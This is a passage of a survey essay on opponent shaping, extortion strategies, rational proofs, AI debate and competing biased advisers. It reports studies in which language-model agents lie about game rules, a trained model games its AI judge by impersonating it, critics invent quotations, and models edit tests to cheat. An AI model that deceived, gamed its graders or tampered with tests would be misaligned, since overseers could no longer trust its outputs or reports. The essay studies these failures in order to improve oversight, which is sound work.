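For example, let β be 1 and γ be 0.9, and suppose cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the learner and +1 for the other agent. If the learner's only earlier advantage was +2, in the previous round, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 1.62 = 1.12, so the learner cooperates more. If that earlier advantage was −2, the adjusted advantage is −2.12, so the learner cooperates less. This produces something close to tit-for-tat.

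The derivation assumes the other agent learns to maximise its own payoff and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × expected payoff), the same form as the quantal-response model of human attackers. Duque and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, LOLA also works by multiplying the two agents' advantages. They also prove that if agents are already at a Nash equilibrium, the added term doesn't move them away from it.

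In the paper's largest test of Advantage Alignment, seven agents pick apples that stop growing back once a patch is bare. Five copies of the trained agent share the orchard with two agents that overharvest. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a heavily trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and the next best method averaged 0.94. The 1.63 is for the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

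Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation of five companies and three investors under climate risk. They first had to make spending on emission cuts 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise individual and collective interests hardly conflicted. With that change, its agents ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners and spent less on cuts, while reducing climate risk to the lowest possible level.

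Part of this cooperation may be a side effect of training. The same paper argues that an agent's estimate of how well it will do lags behind as it improves, so early rounds go better than expected. The sum in brackets is then positive on average, and the formula pushes every agent to help the others. This push fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents have avoided the worst outcomes.

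### Language models that learn from each other

Language models have absorbed human norms of fairness from their training, but without a special method to prevent it, they can still fall into mutual defection. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families on three games, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. The agents, including those that began by cooperating, became greedy in every game.

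In the richest of the games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1. Both send a message, then both claim some number of coins, and if they claim more than ten in total they share in proportion to their claims. Players who always leave the coins to whoever values them more average 50 each per round, whereas two players who always claim everything average 27.5. The table shows average payoffs for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters:

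| What training rewarded | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both agents' payoffs added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own payoff, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the combined payoff treats all other agents as friends. It gives the best result when they are friends, but loses 10 points per round against a greedy agent. Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation and loses only 1.3 points to the greedy agent.

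Piche and colleagues then trained new selfish agents against fixed opponents. Those trained against the Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. Those trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, learned to lie about the rules. An agent would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B would give in.

These results vary across models and from run to run. Two of the eight Qwen runs still ended in greedy play, and with the same settings, all three runs of another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text. Training also requires both agents' payoffs, which competing companies would be unlikely to share, although the trained agent doesn't need them.

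### Working out the opponent from its moves

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents learned to cooperate with each other without any formula for shaping. The agents were small sequence models trained on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple agents with fixed, randomly chosen habits. The learning agents weren't told which kind they were facing, so they had to infer it from the opponent's moves and adapt during the game.

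The learning agents ended up defecting against each other when the researchers told them who they were facing, and also when the researchers removed the simple agents. This is a problem for the friend-or-foe approach, because even a correct label made the outcome worse here. Weis and colleagues' explanation involves extortion, which is discussed below.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to act as an agent's learning rule. After each 20-round match, the network takes as input what both agents did and what its own agent earned, and outputs changes to that agent's strategy. It was trained to maximise the agent's payoff over 100 matches, mostly against copies of itself and naive learners.

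They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent with the discovered rule in only 16.4%, which implies average payoffs of about 0.6 for the naive learner and 4.4 for the agent. The agent achieved this by changing its strategy as the naive learner adapted. When the researchers froze the agent's strategy after the first match, the naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. Two agents that both used the rule cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds.

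In tournaments covering five games, the rule had the highest average score, 0.815 on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best, compared with 0.713 for the runner-up. It came first in the prisoner's dilemma although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings, because the score depended on how much each agent earned, not on whether it beat its opponents. Lee and colleagues left out Advantage Alignment because they could not reproduce its published results.

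### Paying learners to change course

A third party can also influence what agents learn by paying them. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a mediator who watches a repeated game and can pay the players but not fine them. They assume only that the players have low external regret.

In the stag hunt, the mediator could promise 1.1 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Stag is then the better choice whatever the other hunter does: a hunter who chooses it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other hunts stag, and 1.1 instead of 1 if the other hunts hare. Low-regret learners therefore come to hunt stag, and once both do, the mediator pays nothing.

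The mediator still has to pay while the agents learn, and no fixed total budget is enough for games of every length. An agent whose regret over T rounds may grow like √T can ignore 500 in payments over a million rounds and stay within its regret limit of about 1,000. Zhang and colleagues show that the average payment per round can still shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so the total grows like T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the mediator pays 1,000 over 10,000 rounds (0.1 per round) and a million over 100 million rounds (0.01 per round).

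The mediator pays more in games with several moves if it sees only the moves that players make, and not what they would have done in other situations. The average payment then shrinks like T^(−1/8), so the total grows like T^(7/8), and the largest single payment also has to grow with T.

Steering is cheap only if the target is already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation isn't one in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting against a cooperator pays 5 instead of 3. The mediator would have to pay each agent 2 in every round, and the total of 4 equals what the two agents gain by cooperating.

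The owners of learning agents can also influence the outcome by misinforming their own software. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, give the example of two firms that each let a low-regret program decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. Each firm tells its program what its costs are:

| Reported costs | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
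| --- | --- | --- |
| Both report 1/2 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| A reports 3/8, B reports 1/2 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both report 2/5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If firm A understates its costs, its program produces too much, and firm B's program learns to produce less. Firm B can do the same, and in equilibrium both report 2/5 and earn less than if they had been honest. A low-regret program does well given how the other program behaves, but it doesn't account for how its own behaviour changes the other's. The owner can make up for this with a false report.

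### Shaping as extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that some strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can turn an opponent's self-interest against it. One of them cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance of cooperating |
| --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Extortioner cooperated, other defected | 1/2 |
| Extortioner defected, other cooperated | 7/26 |
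| Both defected | 0 |

In a long game, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other agent's, whatever the other agent does. The other agent gets 1 if it always defects, and does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. A learner that only pursues its own payoff will therefore learn to cooperate every time, despite the unequal payoffs.

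Shaping can produce even worse terms. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. One model, the shaper, updated its strategy only after its opponent had done so five times, so training rewarded it for the effect of its moves on the opponent's learning. The shaper cooperated at first and then less and less. It ended up with 3.96 per round and its opponent with 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners playing each other got 1 each.

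The opponent would have done much better by not learning and always defecting, which guarantees 1. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins 1 if two coins match and the other wins 1 if they differ, the opponent lost 0.99 per round. It could have limited its expected loss to zero by tossing its coin fairly. Low external regret would also have protected it from such losses over a long game, because always defecting, or always showing the better side of the coin, would have earned more against the same moves.

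One reply to this objection is that extortion can lead to cooperation when both sides attempt it. Weis and colleagues first trained agents that adapt to their opponent during a game, then trained new agents that learned to extort them. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more. On this account, agents that are told whom they face don't need to adapt during the game, so the other agent has no adaptation to shape.

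Both extortioners have to keep learning for this to work. Two agents that stick to Press and Dyson's strategy each insist on three times the other's gain, so both get 1. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that mutual pressure can end badly. Their tournament included the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Two of the shaping methods had learned to drive straight on, probably because they had trained only against naive learners. They crashed into the discovered rule, which didn't swerve either, and they had the lowest scores of all entrants when they met their own copies.

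Another reply is that the designer chooses the shaper's objective. When Garcia Segura and colleagues made mutual cooperation worth 6 to the shaper, its opponent's payoff rose from 1 to 2.86. In the stag hunt, where both players want the same outcome, shaping raised both payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96 without this change. But rewarding the shaper for the sum of the two payoffs failed in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating always increases the sum, so the shaper cooperated unconditionally and its opponent defected.

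An agent facing Press and Dyson's extortion strategy can also refuse, by defecting until it gets better terms. This lowers its own payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Refusing works only if the agent recognises the extortion and the extortioner can change its strategy. A naive learner doesn't recognise extortion, so it is the agent most vulnerable to shapers, including those that cooperate well with each other.

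### Risking only what the learner has won

Maximin play protects a learner from extortion but also prevents it from taking advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Safe exploitation, which Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm analysed in 2012, allows some of both. Let v be the payoff per round that maximin guarantees. The learner keeps an account, k, which starts at zero. In each round it

1. picks the strategy that does best against its model of the opponent, among those whose worst expected payoff is at least v − k
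2. adds to k the expected payoff of that strategy against what the opponent actually did, minus v.

The account cannot fall below zero, so the learner's expected payoff averages at least v per round, even if its model of the opponent is completely wrong.

Suppose the learner is again playing matching pennies and trying to match, but the opponent can also forfeit 1 point. The guaranteed value, v, is 0. The account stands at 0.5 after earlier forfeits, and the learner believes the opponent shows heads 70% of the time. Always showing heads would earn 0.4 per round if the belief is right, but could lose 1, which is more than the account holds. The account does cover showing heads 75% of the time, which earns 0.2 if the belief is right and has a worst case of −0.5. If the opponent then shows tails, the account drops to zero and the learner returns to tossing a fair coin.

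An opponent that never forfeits but favours heads gives the learner no such opportunity. Choosing by a fair coin flip earns zero on average against any pattern of heads and tails, so the learner has no winnings to risk and can't safely begin to exploit the pattern, however obvious it is. A learner that trusted a fitted model of its opponent would bet on heads at once and accept the risk that the pattern is a trap.

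The same accounting applies to the prisoner's dilemma, where v is 1. Cooperating risks getting 0, so a learner with an empty account must defect, and two such learners defect forever. If the other agent cooperates once, the learner gets 5, adds 4 to its account and can then cooperate in return. Starting the account at 1 instead of 0 would let the learner cooperate first. With that starting balance, tit-for-tat always stays within the limit, because whenever it cooperates after the first round, the other agent has just cooperated, which leaves at least 2 points in the account.

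## AI systems as advisers who may lie

Someone who takes advice from a more capable AI system may never find out whether the answer was right, whereas a player in a repeated game can see the payoff from each round. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have modeled this problem as a conversation between a powerful adviser, or prover, who knows the answer to a question, and a weak judge, or verifier, who must decide whether to believe the adviser. How much the judge can learn, and how quickly, depends on what it assumes about the adviser's motives.

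### Proofs that withstand any liar

An interactive proof protects the judge against the worst case. The judge asks questions, usually with some randomness, and then accepts or rejects the adviser's claim. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) give the usual standard in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*. An honest adviser can get a true claim accepted with probability at least 2/3, and no strategy gets a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3. Repeating the conversation makes both kinds of error rarer.

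Suppose an adviser claims that two wines are different, and the judge can't taste any difference. The judge tosses a coin in secret to decide which wine to pour, and asks the adviser to name it. An adviser who can tell the wines apart is always right. If the wines are identical, the adviser can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests. The tests give the judge good evidence about a difference it can't taste, whatever reason an adviser might have to lie.

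Interactive proofs can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took, but they may need many rounds of questions.

### Paying for an answer nobody checks

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) replaces the malicious adviser with one who only wants to be paid. The judge doesn't have to test the adviser's answer as long as the true answer pays the adviser the most.

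Their main example is a counting problem. A logical formula has n yes-or-no variables, so there are 2ⁿ ways to set them, called assignments. The judge wants to know how many of these make the formula true. Checking one assignment is easy, but with 100 variables nobody could check them all. The judge and the adviser proceed as follows:

1. The adviser states the fraction q of assignments that satisfy the formula.
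2. The judge picks one assignment at random and checks it. Let b be 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The judge pays the adviser 1 − (b − q)².

The payment is a version of the Brier score, originally a way to grade weather forecasts, scaled here so that the most the adviser can earn is 1. If the true fraction is p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The adviser controls only the last term, so misstating the fraction by d lowers its expected payment by d². If a quarter of the assignments satisfy the formula, an honest adviser can expect a payment of 0.8125, while one who says "half" can expect 0.75. The judge gets the exact count after checking a single assignment, but its only reason to believe the count is that lying would have lowered the adviser's expected payment.

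Azar and Micali prove that one message from the adviser is enough for any counting problem of this kind. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, one-message proofs that withstand every liar can't handle all of these problems. When conversations can be long, rational and interactive proofs can settle exactly the same questions. Assuming self-interest therefore saves the judge time but doesn't extend what it can eventually learn.

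### Why a millionth matters

With ten variables there are 1,024 assignments, so an adviser whose count is off by one loses (1/1,024)², or about one millionth, of the maximum payment. Each extra variable divides this loss by four.

A judge that wanted only a rough count could tolerate such a small error, but it could also get a rough count by checking a few hundred assignments itself. It needs the adviser when the exact count matters, as when it must decide whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. The answer then changes from no to yes when the count goes from 512 to 513.

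Chen and colleagues point out that advisers may not care about tiny losses, and that the payment also has to cover the cost of computing the answer. An adviser who tests 100 random assignments instead of all 1,024 does about a tenth of the work and loses at most 0.25% of the maximum payment on average. The judge would need a maximum payment of about $1 million to make a one-assignment error cost the adviser $1. For some other problems, Chen and colleagues design payments under which any wrong answer costs the adviser a fixed share of the budget.

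A small margin also leaves the judge exposed to anyone with an outside interest in the answer. If the maximum payment is $1,000, misstating the count by one costs about a tenth of a cent, so a bribe of one cent is enough to make the lie profitable.

Keeping an adviser honest is harder when the judge asks several questions in a row, since the adviser might lie about the first to get more profitable questions later. Azar and Micali prevent this by making the rewards for later answers too small to make up for what the adviser loses by lying earlier. With ten variables, each answer can earn only about a millionth as much as the one before.

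*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) shows that, under standard assumptions, a judge can settle more questions with several advisers than with one by cross-checking their answers and paying them accordingly. This holds even if every wrong answer must cost the advisers a fixed share of the budget. The advisers work as a team to maximise their total pay. Another approach is to make them opponents.

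### Setting two advisers against each other

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. The debate is a zero-sum game, though *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the original paper mentioned this only briefly. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, and the designer tries to find rules under which the debater arguing for the truth wins.

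Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of one AI system that writes a long piece of software and another that looks for flaws in it. The second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which depends on a software library. The judge then only has to check which version of the library is installed.

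A dishonest debater can defeat this method by breaking an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. The opponent may know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to have the opponent estimate the probability that each part is true. The debater who made the argument must then show where an estimate is wrong, and loses if neither side can find a flaw.

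Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose simpler rules. Suppose Alice is defending a claim, and everyone agrees that it is true if most published papers on the subject support it. Alice says that two-thirds do. Her opponent, Bob, picks one of those papers at random, and the judge checks whether it supports the claim. If the claim is false, at most half of all the papers support it, so at least a quarter of the ones Alice counted do not. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her, which rises to about 94% over ten tries.

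If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about only one, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument depends on too few pieces of evidence. For an argument with three levels, each as robust as the two-thirds majority, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1 in 64. If each claim rests on 99 others, checking the whole argument would mean checking nearly a million claims.

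Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee is weaker, because it holds only on average over many questions and the critic's winning strategy depends on the author's. The drawback is that Alice also loses when the claim is true but exactly 50 of 99 papers support it. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can find flaws with substantially less work if it uses human judgement only to answer individual questions. Their guarantee also holds only if the judge answers the final, simple question correctly.

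### Debates with real judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on human judges who knew little about the subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

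An accuracy of 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of people who combined their judgements by weighted voting reached 65.3%. AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a partial explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better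 than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

### Advisers with different biases

A debater cares only about winning, but a commercial adviser may care about what its user does next. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults AI systems that want patients to do well but also favour their sponsors' drugs. For example, suppose that two companies each value a prescription for their own drug at 0.3, on top of the benefit to the patient:

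| Utility | Drug A | Drug B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Company A's adviser | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Company B's adviser | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average of the advisers | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The advisers' average is exactly 0.15 higher than the doctor's utility for both drugs, so their biases cancel out. In general, let u be the user's utility and Uᵢ that of adviser i. Both depend on the user's action, a, and on the state of the world, y. Collina and colleagues require that there be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every a and y,

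|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The condition requires the user's utility, apart from a constant, to lie within ε of the convex hull of the advisers' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages. No single adviser's utility has to be close to the user's.

In the simplest version of their game, each company commits to how its adviser will answer. The user works out which adviser would serve her best and consults only that one. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, her utility is at most 2ε below what she would get from an adviser who shared her goals exactly.

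Suppose drug A is better for half of the patients and drug B for the other half, by the same margin as in the table. The doctor uses company A's adviser, which always recommends drug A. The doctor's average utility is then 0.55, and so is company B's. If company B offers honest advice, the doctor switches to it and gets 0.6, while company B gets 0.75 because half of the patients take its drug. Company B gains by offering honest advice, so the original arrangement was not an equilibrium.

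The general proof works the same way. If the user were doing worse than the theorem's guarantee, any adviser could win her over by offering the advice that is best for her. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by doing this, so each must already be doing at least as well as it would under that advice. Their weighted average is therefore also at least as high as it would be under that advice, and the user does at most 2ε worse than she would under it.

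One saboteur among the advisers doesn't weaken this guarantee, because it can be given zero weight. A bias that all advisers share is more serious, because averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose every company gains 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug, and no patient needs one. The smallest possible ε is then 0.15 however many companies compete, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.3.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge making strong assumptions. The companies must reach an equilibrium of a very complicated game, and the user must evaluate the advisers correctly and make the best use of their advice. A Nash equilibrium also doesn't rule out collusion, so companies that compete for years might agree to stay equally biased, much as Braverman and colleagues' contractors agreed to hand over nothing.

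To test the convex hull condition, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, then rate them again under 100 rewordings of its instructions. The best weighted average of the reworded versions had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. For predicting people's film ratings, the reduction was about 71%. But ε is the largest gap over all actions and states, so it can be large even when the average error is small. Rewordings of one prompt also may not resemble the biases of rival companies. In simulated markets with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second adviser usually helped considerably.

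### Whether rewards reach a trained model

Rational proofs, debate and competition all assume that advisers pursue their payoffs. Azar and Micali note that the adviser needn't want money, since any process that picks the answer with the highest reward would do. Developers hope that training is such a process. It makes a model more likely to repeat whatever its grader scored highly, but it needn't make the model pursue high scores. A model that pursues correct answers and one that pursues high scores behave alike until the grader makes a mistake.

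Tiny margins are an even greater problem in training than in a contract. In the earlier example, a quarter of the assignments satisfy a formula with ten variables. Suppose that training compares the true count with one that is off by one, using the same random tests for both. It takes about 800,000 tests for the true count's average advantage to match the random variation. A model trained only on the payments it receives might therefore never learn to report the true count.

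*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of larger incentives. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The training never used the correct answers, so the researchers could use them to check the judge's decisions.

When the model worked alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to game the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

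In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned the share of the judge's votes that the solution didn't get. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

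The rewards changed the model's behaviour even when they conflicted with its instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to argue against every solution, but both groups ended up attacking and nitpicking. When the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. On this evidence, rewards teach a model to satisfy the judge, which is useful only as far as the judge rewards the truth.

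The critics also exploited the judge's weaknesses. Without a word limit, they won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. With a weaker judge, they invented quotations, though letting the author reply partly offset the damage. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to recognise correct solutions when that was its only task, so being right was evidently not enough to convince the judge.

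Researchers disagree about how encouraging such results are. Kenton and colleagues consider their results good news for debate, but warn that debaters will probably game the judge unless designers restrict them. They contrast their findings with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable under rules that make honesty the best strategy against any opponent.

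A model may also carry over what it learns from rewards to situations where nobody rewards it. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by editing the tests. Some then behaved dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to programming. A designer who assumes the model simply seeks reward would not have predicted this.

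Kenton and colleagues succeeded with a model they had told to answer wrongly, but they might not have succeeded with one that had acquired a harmful aim in earlier training. They call their test relatively mild, because an instruction is easier to override than a learned aim. Some overseers therefore plan for a model that acts against them, regardless of what its training rewarded.
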